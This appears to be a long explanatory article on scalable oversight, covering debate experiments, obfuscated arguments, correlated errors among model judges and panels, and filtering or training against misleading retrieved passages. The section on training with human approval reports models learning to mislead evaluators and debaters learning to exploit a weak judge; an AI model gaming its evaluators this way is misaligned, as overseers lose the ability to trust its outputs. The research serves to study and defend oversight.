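The paper's title does not describe the models' mixed results well. GPT-5.2 improved. Claude Sonnet 4's decline after debate narrowly missed statistical significance, but its decline after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, was significant (p = .041). Gemma 3 4B did no better than chance after the debate, although it had answered many of the questions correctly beforehand.

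The larger models also started out much more accurate than the people. Even after Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell and people's accuracy rose, the model was still much more accurate. Because the models already had most of the facts right, arguments could correct few of their answers but could overturn many.

To make the starting positions more alike, Carro and colleagues told models to hold true beliefs in half of the runs and false ones in the other half. Debate then raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed. In the runs where Claude was told to hold a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers caution that the models may have been following their instructions rather than revising a belief.

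### Flaws that nobody can locate

In these debates, the honest side could usually point to a flaw in the other side's case. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which the honest side cannot do this. For example, a dishonest debater might defend a false claim with an argument of 100 technical steps, one of which is wrong, but neither debater can tell which.

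The argument looks so much like a proof that the honest debater can know it is wrong and still be unable to refute it. Insisting that there is a mistake somewhere doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is correct. Checking one step at random would probably miss the mistake, since 99 of the 100 steps are sound.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a reply in 2025 called prover–estimator debate, which Carro and colleagues cite as a way to mitigate the problem. It works roughly as follows:

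1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to find a flaw.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that smaller claim until the judge can check the point directly.

In the example, the estimator might give every step a 99% chance of being correct. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all 100 are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without knowing where the flaw is. If the prover doesn't know where it is either, there is no obvious step for the prover to challenge.

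The method's theoretical guarantee covers only stable arguments, in which small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion much. The 100-step argument is unstable, because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 100% raises the probability of the conclusion from 37% to 100%. An honest prover with a true claim would have to find a stable argument for it, and there may not always be one.

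The QuALITY experiments do not test this problem, since a single quotation can often expose a false claim about a short story. Michael and colleagues accept that some debates may become too complex for the judge to follow. They hope that a judge who can't follow the debate would at least remain unsure, but their judges were overconfident when they reported probabilities above 90%.

### Training on human approval

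A model can learn to make a misleading case without being told to defend a wrong answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of. Human ratings are expensive, so the training usually relies on an automatic score that imitates them.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer QuALITY questions and argue for its answers. They trained one version on a score that imitated people's judgments of arguments on this task, and another on a score that imitated the general preferences of people who compare chatbots online. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, rewarding it when a program passed its two simplest tests. This reward was a fair stand-in for the human evaluators' checks, since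 they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

People then judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from before or after the training. They had three minutes per question, with access to the story, or ten minutes per program.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
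| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs | 31.3 | 45.7 | Not given here | 18.3 points higher |

*Percentages, except in the last cell.*

Training barely improved the models' correctness, but it raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points. When models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators reached the wrong verdict more than half the time, even though a correct verdict earned them twice as much as an incorrect one.

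Wen and colleagues measured approval of wrong outputs only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question had two options, so the wrong answer was the same both times and only the argument for it had changed. The approval results are therefore good evidence that a more convincing case for the same wrong answer causes more errors.

The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence, kept their false arguments consistent, and made subtler errors about causes. Their faulty programs were harder to read, often passed every test the evaluators wrote, and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. Training thus removed many of the cues that would have exposed an error.

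The study used small models and strict time limits, so its percentages may not apply to newer systems or overseers with more time. The same incentive can affect debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training debaters against a weaker model judge improved accuracy on mathematics problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment they cite, debate training led to less exploitation of flawed rewards than ordinary training on a model's feedback did.

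### Related and unrelated evidence for the wrong answer

These experiments compare debate with consultancy, judging with and without advocates, and more persuasive arguments with less persuasive ones. None of them compares how related misleading evidence and unrelated filler affect human overseers.

The closest comparison is an attention check in the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, which sometimes backed the wrong answer with an argument or quotations from a different question about the same story. The median worker answered 88.9% of the check questions correctly, while judges were right on roughly 68 to 72% of ordinary questions with arguments. The difference is in the expected direction, but the comparison is loose. The check questions included other easy items, and the mismatch revealed the answer, because only the right answer had relevant support. Irrelevant pages in a long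 report don't give readers this hint.

Consultancy still supports the narrower inference that near-misses help a dishonest consultant, who needs material that seems to fit the wrong answer. Skilled people who could quote from a whole story persuaded judges to accept 40% of wrong answers. They would presumably have succeeded far less often if they could quote only unrelated passages, since a judge could often expose the irrelevance with one question.

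That is a reason to expect a plausible quotation to mislead a judge more than an irrelevant one of the same length. It does not apply to overseers who have to find the evidence themselves among hundreds of irrelevant pages, which could harm their judgment by using up the time they need to check the answer. This problem hardly arose in these experiments because the advocates' material was short.

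## Why adding more judges may not remove the error

If one judge can fall for a plausible case, an obvious remedy is to ask several and follow the majority. This works when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and the judges err independently. The Marquis de Condorcet set out the principle in 1785. If each of n judges (an odd number) is right with probability p, the probability of a correct majority is

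the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of n.

| Judges | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

*Probability that the majority is right.*

If a near-miss lowers each judge's accuracy from 70% to 40%, a panel of nine reaches the right verdict only about 27% of the time. The panel is then less accurate than any one of its members, and adding more judges lowers its accuracy further. The judges in the last column are still independent, in that one judge's mistake on a question does not make another's more likely, but the near-miss has made every judge less accurate.

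Overall accuracy can hide this. If one question in five contains such a near-miss, a single judge is right 64% of the time and a panel of nine is right 77%, which looks like a clear improvement. With more judges, accuracy approaches 80%, and nearly all the remaining errors are on the near-miss questions.

### Bias and scatter in an averaged score

Judges often give scores instead of votes. Suppose that their scores are too high by a certain amount on average (the bias), that each judge's errors vary around this amount with standard deviation σ, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The average of n scores then has an expected squared error of

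bias² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

- **bias²** comes from the error that all the judges have on average. Averaging nine scores that are each 2 points too high gives a score that is 2 points too high.
- **ρσ²** comes from variation that the judges share. When one judge overrates an answer, the others tend to overrate it too. This term doesn't contain n.
- **(1 − ρ)σ²/n** comes from each judge's own random scatter, which shrinks as the panel grows.

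Suppose judges score on a ten-point scale with a shared bias of 2, and their errors have a standard deviation (σ) of 3 and a correlation (ρ) of 0.4. One judge then has an expected squared error of 4 + 3.6 + 5.4 = 13, or a typical error of 3.6 points. Averaging nine judges reduces the typical error to 2.9 points, and averaging an unlimited number would reduce it only to 2.8.

A near-miss's effect on the judges can appear in either of the first two terms. If every answer under review contains the same kind of near-miss, the effect is a bias. If only some answers do, the judges overrate those answers together, which raises ρ.

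The last two terms also give a common measure of a panel's worth. Nine judges with ρ = 0.4 have the same variance as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / 4.2 ≈ 2.1

independent judges. However large the panel, this effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, here 2.5. The measure ignores bias, though, and it is a poor guide to how often a majority will be right. In the example with near-misses in one question out of five, the judges' errors have a correlation of only about 0.06 across all questions, but no number of judges can get past 80%.

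### Passages that mislead several models

The arithmetic matters only if near-misses mislead most judges in the same way. There is fairly direct evidence that they do for models that answer questions. Amiraz and colleagues ranked passages by how much they distracted each of seven models and found that the rankings were strongly correlated. They conclude that the effect depends mostly on the passage and little on the model.

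That conclusion goes somewhat too far, because two models can rank passages in a similar order and still differ greatly in how many of those passages cause errors. One question is when a car first had an airbag, and the reference answer is the 1970s. A passage about an airbag patent filed on 5 August 1952 has a distracting effect of 0.95 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.80 for Falcon-3-7B, but 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for Qwen-2.5-7B. A panel might outvote the models that this passage misleads, but it could not do so for the *One Piece* passage, which distracted all seven models.

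### How often models make the same mistake

Larger studies have measured shared errors without examining their causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and, for each pair of models, considered only the questions both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

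Pairs of models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

Near-misses would produce this pattern, because models that err will tend to pick the most plausible wrong option. But mistakes in the answer key would produce it too, because good models would then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. That might explain part of why agreement rises with accuracy.

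Shared mistakes distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, the results overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so raw agreement says little. Their measure is

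(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Observed agreement uses the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models that favour different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

Nine models then graded free-text answers from other models without an answer key. They gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and grade. Accurate models also tend to resemble good graders, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%.

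Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues found something similar, but both teams used data from the same HuggingFace leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be.

### What nine graders are worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel much like the one in the opening example. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Measured against the majority label from 100 people, each model was right 64% to 72% of the time.

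If the nine models had voted independently, given their accuracy at each level of difficulty, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if they had voted independently. Even when all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

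The models also tended to err in the same direction. On those 51 pairs, about half of the errors were wrong choices of "contradiction", though that was the right label for only 16.5% of all pairs. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most of the 100 people did not share. But the effective number rose only to 2.7 on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 2.0 on RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is clearer. The panel scored 92.7% on that test, lower than its best member's 95.5%.

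Kohli estimates that panels of ten people provide the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same sentences. The comparison probably favors people because the same annotators set the answer key, so a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

Newer models share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two such judges erred independently, both would be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about 5%. Still, the three models together were right far more often than a panel of weaker models whose errors were less correlated, because the stronger models made fewer errors to begin with.

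### Proofs with one wrong step

Those studies count errors of every kind. To find out whether graders have particular trouble with plausible errors, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic, without planting any mistakes, and then judge each other's solutions without seeing the correct answers. When a stronger model wrote the solutions, graders rejected far fewer of the wrong ones and accepted only slightly more of the right ones.

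The mistakes of strong models seem to be harder to see. Strong models also tend to fail on harder problems, but this is less likely to be the explanation, because the rate at which graders caught wrong solutions had no consistent relationship with difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o check solutions from two Gemma models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, and kept only those it accepted. This shrank the accuracy gap between the two models by 76%, largely because the weaker model's errors were easier to remove.

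A flawed proof can be an especially good near-miss. As *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out, every step after a false claim in the middle can still follow logically from what precedes it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models check 53 flawed proofs and 247 correct ones. DeepSeek-Reasoner caught 47% of the flawed proofs, Llama 405B 59%, o4-mini 60% and Gemini 3.1 all of them. Because there were only 53 flawed proofs, Gemini 3.1's true miss rate could still be around 5%.

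False alarms were more common than missed flaws. GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of the correct proofs, and DeepSeek-V3 rejected all of them, so its objections were no evidence of a flaw.

If all flawed proofs were equally hard to catch, a majority of nine independent graders like o4-mini would catch 73% of them, while nine like DeepSeek-Reasoner would catch only about 43%. Rejecting a proof whenever any grader objects would catch more flawed proofs, but nine independent graders with GPT-5.2's false-alarm rate would also reject 68% of correct proofs.

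Partial marks are harder to get right than a verdict of valid or invalid. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, created 48 flawed solutions by inserting subtle errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, into correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They meant the errors to resemble honest mistakes, not to manipulate the graders.

Two human experts marked the solutions from 0 to 7 and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and none of the 20 models agreed with the experts that well. The experts gave the same mark only 58% of the time, so the marks used to assess the models also contain some disagreement.

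### Confident people and misleading questions

People who judge separately can also make the same mistake, and their confidence then makes the problem worse. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, asked people which of two lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger, and how sure they were. Koriat then paired the participants' answers and took the more confident answer from each pair.

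| Whose answer counts | Most people right | Most people wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The better member of the pair | 82.5 | 26.6 |
| The more confident member on each item | 85.9 | 19.9 |
| The less confident member on each item | Not given here | 31.9 |

*Percentage of correct answers, by whether most participants got the item right.*

On ordinary items, choosing the more confident member's answer was more accurate than relying on the better member of the pair. On misleading items, it was less accurate than relying on either member alone, and the less confident answer was more likely to be correct. Koriat defined misleading items as those that most participants got wrong, so the low scores in the last column are expected, but the link between higher confidence and wrong answers is a finding.

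Koriat proposes that people draw on a shared set of cues and feel confident when the cues that happen to come to mind agree. When asked whether Australia's capital is Canberra or Sydney, most people can think of more reasons to pick Sydney, so those who wrongly choose it tend to be more confident than those who choose Canberra. Confidence therefore tracks the most common answer, which is usually but not always correct.

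Koriat (2017), in *Can People Identify “Deceptive” or “Misleading” Items*, reports that group discussion of misleading items amplifies the error and makes people more confident in it.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A minority may know both the right answer and why others will miss it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, devised a voting rule that uses this second piece of knowledge:

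1. Ask each person for an answer.
2. Ask each person to predict what share of the others will give each answer.
3. Choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

In one study, most people said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is a large and famous city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't fix the result, since both sides were about equally sure. But people who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered.

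To see why the rule works, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60% say yes because it is not. People know both figures but not which case they are in. If they start by thinking the two cases equally likely and then update on their own opinion, they predict on average that 73% will say yes, but only 60% do. "No" gets 40% of the votes against a predicted 27%, so the rule correctly picks "no" even though most people voted yes.

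Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where most people predicted a fairly even split, so their predictions added little useful information.

The rule seems promising for near-misses that some judges see through. A judge who notices that 1 August 1843 is Robert Lincoln's birthday can also guess that others will overlook the first name. If nobody notices, the rule has no informed minority to recover, and Prelec and colleagues accept that misleading evidence can still lead it to a wrong answer. Evidence on models is less encouraging so far. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) used the rule as a baseline for combining language models, and its own methods were more accurate in every combination of models and datasets.

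### What different judges add

But real panels need not consist of near-copies. Judges with different information, training or methods should make different mistakes, so some of the shared error should cancel. Koriat's data support this for ordinary items. Two people's choices had a correlation of 0.02, compared with 0.63 for one person's choices a week apart. The more confident answer was more accurate than the less confident one by 6.6 percentage points when the answers came from two people, but by only 2.7 when they came from one person's two attempts.

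Choosing models from different companies does little to make their errors independent. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same company had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping one model per company lowered the effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9. Asking the models to reason step by step also lowered it to 1.9. Among more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes, the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

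Mixing strong and weak models reduced the correlation more. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on RewardBench and on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of responses labelled for safety.

| Panel | Effective judges, RewardBench | Majority right, RewardBench | Effective judges, SafeRLHF | Majority right, SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
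| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| All eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

Adding the five small models to the six strong ones roughly doubled the effective number of judges on RewardBench, but raised accuracy by only 1.5 points there and 4 points on SafeRLHF. According to the paper's introduction, the mixed panel was the most accurate of all, but the panel of three did better on RewardBench. On SafeRLHF, the mixed panel beat the panel of three by 10 pairs out of 300, and its 71.3% accuracy was about the average for GPT, Claude and Grok each judging alone.

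Changing how a model grades can help, even without adding a second model. Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible mark in turn, then repeatedly rate how fair each mark was, with more attempts spent on the promising ones. The resulting marks agreed with the experts' marks better than a majority vote of 16 separate gradings by the same model. The models still agreed with the experts less than the two experts agreed with each other.

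*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) gives a reason to look for new evidence before adding judges. In its model, critics from the same family share a blind spot. If 10% of claims are wrong and a fifth of those fall in the blind spot, 2% of claims stay wrong however many such critics check them. Lowering that figure requires shrinking the blind spot, for example with another source, a tool, a human expert or a formal check.

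In the opening example, if four of the nine misled judges had a second source that made them right 80% of the time, and the other five stayed at 40%, the majority would be right about 70% of the time instead of 27%. That is still worse than any one of the four informed judges, because the other five are less accurate and also vote. A majority vote among just three informed judges would be right about 90% of the time. An organisation needs some questions with trusted answers to identify the informed judges, which is also how Kohli knew which single model was best.

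## Designing model context and evaluator inputs

Keeping near-misses out of the context is the most direct protection against them, but removing only some of them may help no more than removing the same amount of noise. Gao and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of questions. They started with two contexts of about 131,000 tokens that had opposite mixtures of distractors. They then removed about 20,000 tokens at a time, taking only near-misses from one context and only random Wikipedia passages from the other.

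| Context length (tokens) | Removing near-misses | Removing random passages |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 80% | 20% |
| 89,000 | 71% | 29% |
| 47,000 | 44% | 56% |
| 27,000 | 3% | 97% |

*Share of the distractors that were near-misses at each length.*

As contexts were shortened from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount with both methods. The results differed only at 27,000 tokens, where the models did better with almost no near-misses left. Gao and colleagues also shortened contexts while holding the share of near-misses at 20%, 50% or 80%, and the three accuracy curves largely overlapped. Most of the gain therefore came from having less text.

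This result doesn't quite fit the attention account. Removing random passages left about 26,000 tokens of near-misses in place throughout, so accuracy should hardly have changed if near-misses take nearly all the attention that goes to distractors. Either ordinary random passages draw more attention than the repeated filler Gao and colleagues used to measure the margins, or length itself does harm, as in the experiments by Du and colleagues.

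For a very long context, it seems reasonable to cut whatever the model is least likely to need, without first checking whether it is noise or a near-miss. Checking seems more useful when the context has only five passages, because removing one near-miss may leave no others.

Gao and colleagues recommend that developers favour precision over recall in search, accepting that they will miss some relevant passages in order to return fewer wrong ones. The filtering experiments support this only weakly, because the filter never removed the gold passage. In the search comparisons, where a search could miss the gold passage, the benefit of finding it more often outweighed the harm from extra near-misses.

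### The risk of losing the gold passage

Ghaffari and colleagues include this risk in their limit on accuracy. They consider a gate, a filter that lets through at most K of the N distractors and loses the decisive item with probability η. Let q be the probability that one distractor scores too low to crowd out the decisive item. Without a gate, their limit is a₀ + (1 − a₀)q^N, where a₀ is the accuracy of a model that barely attends to the evidence. With a gate, they give

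accuracy ≤ η + a₀ + (1 − a₀)q^K.

The formula is correct but loose, because it allows the model a right answer every time the gate loses the evidence. A larger η therefore raises the limit, although losing evidence is a cost. If a model without the decisive item is right at most a₀ of the time, a tighter limit follows:

accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − η)(1 − a₀)q^K.

The gate raises the limit only if (1 − η)q^K is greater than q^N. For example, take a₀ = 0 and q = Φ(3) ≈ 0.9987, with a gate that keeps 16 distractors.

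| Distractors before the gate | No gate | Gate that loses the evidence 6% of the time | Gate that loses it 21% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87% | 92% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 92% | 77% |

*Upper limit on accuracy.*

The less reliable gate helps with 1,000 distractors but hurts with 100. These are limits on accuracy, not predictions, but they illustrate why the same filter can suit a large collection and not a small one.

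Ghaffari and colleagues tested the trade-off with GPT-4.1 on 100 HotpotQA questions, each of which needs two gold paragraphs. They added other paragraphs until the context reached a set length. The gate was a keyword search that kept the 16 best-matching paragraphs in their original order. For the three longest contexts, they also tried keeping 64, 128 or 192 paragraphs, which retained both gold paragraphs for 93–94% of questions.

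| Context length (tokens) | Paragraphs | Gate of 16 kept both gold paragraphs | Correct, no gate | Correct, gate of 16 | Correct, larger gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 29 | 94 | 66 | 64 | Not tested |
| 32,000 | 232 | 92 | 65 | 65 | Not tested |
| 128,000 | 930 | 86 | 59 | 64 | 62 |
| 256,000 | 1,857 | 82 | 59 | 58 | 64 |
| 512,000 | 3,711 | 79 | 57 | 59 | 64 |

*Percentage of questions, except in the first two columns.*

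Up to 32,000 tokens, the gate made no detectable difference. At 512,000 tokens, it clearly helped on the 79 questions where it kept the evidence, with GPT-4.1 right 71% of the time with the gate and 59% without it. But the gate lost evidence on the other 21, which cancelled most of the gain. Keeping 192 paragraphs produced a net gain of 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 14, so the benefit is likely but not certain.

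The larger gate also cut the prompt from about 504,000 tokens to 25,000. That saving alone could justify a gate that leaves accuracy unchanged.

This test is better evidence about noise than about near-misses. Most of the thousands of added paragraphs probably had little to do with the question. A keyword search keeps paragraphs that share words with the question, so the gate removed mostly noise and kept many near-misses. Anyone using such a gate should measure how often it keeps all the necessary evidence and expect to need a larger K as the collection grows.

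### Scoring each passage before answering

A language model can judge passages more carefully than a keyword search can. In *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a model scored each passage from 0 to 5, and the highest-scoring passages went into the context. The number of passages was the same with and without scoring, so a shorter context cannot explain the results.

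In one experiment, Mistral-7B answered 500 trivia questions. Each question came with up to five passages of real evidence and five distractors, and the system selected five passages from this pool.

| How the system selected passages | Distractors written to support a wrong answer | Distractors taken from other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original order, no scoring | 41.6 | 71.4 |
| One relevance score per passage | 47.8 | 78.2 |
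| One quality score per passage | 51.4 | 77.2 |
| Average of three quality scores | 51.0 | 76.8 |

*Percentage of questions answered correctly.*

In the first row, accuracy was almost 30 points lower with near-misses than with noise, even though the questions and the real evidence were the same. This is probably close to the worst case, because every near-miss stated a plausible wrong answer outright.

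Scoring helped with both kinds of distractor, but the best result with near-misses was 20 points below the result with unrelated passages and no scoring. Asking the same model three times gave no further improvement, presumably because it mostly repeated its mistakes.

Giving each passage a single relevance score also improved average accuracy across five models on three other benchmarks. It did not help every model, and it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 65.8% to 63.7% on a benchmark of conflicting web pages. On the same benchmark, scoring raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by 11.4 points when only three passages fit in the context, but by 2.1 points when ten fit and almost none had to be left out. Small rerankers scored passages about as well as language models did, so a developer can often avoid an extra language model call for every passage.

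### Abstaining when the evidence looks wrong

If a system cannot identify which passage is misleading, it can decline to answer. Won and colleagues built a system called Sieve and Sage that handles conflicting evidence and missing evidence separately. A small classifier first checks the retrieved documents for signs that some are misleading. If it finds any, the system abstains without calling the large model. Otherwise the large model either answers or reports that the evidence is missing.

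On a set of 491 medical questions, Sieve and Sage gave 140 incorrect answers, compared with 319 for an earlier system that could also abstain. But it did worse on the 116 questions that the benchmark classed as answerable. It attempted 86.2% of them and got 46.0% of those attempts right, while the earlier system attempted 91.4% and got 50.9% right.

These percentages imply about 54 wrong answers to the answerable questions, compared with 52 for the earlier system. The whole improvement therefore came from the other 375 questions, where the benchmark scored abstaining as correct and any answer as incorrect. Many of these questions had a gold passage as well as a misleading one, so some of the answers scored as incorrect may have been right. The result is good evidence that the classifier recognises suspicious evidence, but not that the system's answers became more accurate. Whether the tradeoff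 is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do and on whether someone can take over the questions the system declines.

When the classifier flags a set of five documents, the system can also try to recover by removing each document in turn and checking the remaining four. On flagged questions from two general-knowledge sets, this led to the right answer 86.7% and 94.3% of the time, compared with 71.6% and 77.4% for passing the questions to another agent. The method probably works best when only one document is misleading, since removing either of two would leave the other. Won and colleagues created most of the misleading documents artificially and note that real retrieval failures may be more complicated.

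If nothing relevant remains, an empty context may be better than one filled with irrelevant material. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested two models under three conditions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.6% with all the necessary material, 20.0% with irrelevant material and 31.6% with none. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 94.8%, 20.4% and 44.6% under the same conditions. Some of the loss from irrelevant material may be due to refusals rather than false answers.

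### Training a model to resist near-misses

Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. In one version of the training data, the passages were the top search results. In a second, a reranker had reordered the results. In the third, the researchers used the most distracting passages they could find or generate, and included a gold passage for only half of the questions.

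| Passages used in training | Gold passage absent | Gold passage present | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Top search results | 21.0 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
| Reranked results | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Most distracting passages | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 |

*Percentage of test questions from Natural Questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly.*

Training on highly distracting passages helped most overall, but on questions with a gold passage, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 3 points lower than it did after training on ordinary search results. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B benefited more. On one set of questions it had not trained on, it scored about 7.5 points higher than the versions trained on ordinary search results.

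The large gain without a gold passage must have come from the model recalling more answers from memory, since the context did not contain the answer. That is useful for general knowledge, but a law firm that wants answers only from its own files might prefer a model that abstains.

*Lost in the Noise* tried several ways to make Qwen3-4B more robust. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning has the model try many answers and rewards the correct ones. The paper's own method adds a second reward for picking out helpful information. The model copies or paraphrases the information it selects into a marked part of its reasoning, and it earns the reward if a judge model finds that this matches the information that was actually helpful.

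| Method | Harmonic mean, 11 datasets | Ordinary mean, 11 datasets | Ordinary mean, 3 document datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 34.4 | 26.5 |
| Prompting only | 25.0 | 35.5 | 27.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 25.2 | 18.4 |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.5 | 40.8 | 27.4 |
| Reward for correct answers and for using the right source | 33.4 | 42.9 | 29.7 |

*Scores with near-misses in the context. The paper reports the harmonic mean, and the ordinary means come from its results for each dataset.*

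Rewarding the right source worked best, but it added only about 3 points to the average on document questions, where near-misses usually do the most harm. Gains were larger elsewhere, such as on contest mathematics, where the score rose from 14.4 to 25.5. Some of the overall improvement may therefore reflect better general reasoning rather than resistance to near-misses. The larger Qwen3-30B gained less, with its harmonic mean rising from 41.6 to 44.4.

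The paper attributes the damage from supervised fine-tuning to forgetting, in which new training erases older abilities. Amiraz and colleagues got better results with supervised fine-tuning, but their models give short, direct answers and were trained on short factual questions. It would be risky to assume that a training set full of near-misses will help, without also testing the model on clean inputs and its other tasks.

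### What to show an evaluator

An evaluator needs the material that an answer was supposed to rely on. Kumar and colleagues had three models judge whether claims followed from their sources. Without the source, the models' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on sound and on faulty claims) was between 0.565 and 0.587, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. With the source, it rose to between 0.775 and 0.795. The worst judge with the source did much better than the best judge without it, although the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

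But the source doesn't solve the whole problem, since it can contain a near-miss. Four other measures look promising, although the evidence for them is uneven.

| Measure | Error it targets | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show the strongest rival answer | Accepting a one-sided case | Tested in debates, with mixed results when judges already have the evidence |
| Link each claim to its source and the surrounding text | Accepting unsupported claims or misleading quotations | Sources and citations tested, surrounding text inferred |
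| Ask what would rule the answer out | Overlooking a detail that does not match | Inferred from experiments on people |
| Judge relevance before giving a verdict | Relying on a passage about something else | Tested for models that answer questions, inferred for evaluators |

Showing a rival answer lets the evaluator compare it with the proposed one. An evaluator who sees only "1 August 1843" and a passage about a Lincoln may accept the date. If "12 February 1809" appears beside it with its own passage, the evaluator can more easily notice that the passages give different first names. The debate experiments support this, since most of the benefit came from reading two opposing cases together. The rival should be the best alternative that a separate search can find, because a weak one could make the proposed answer look better than it is.

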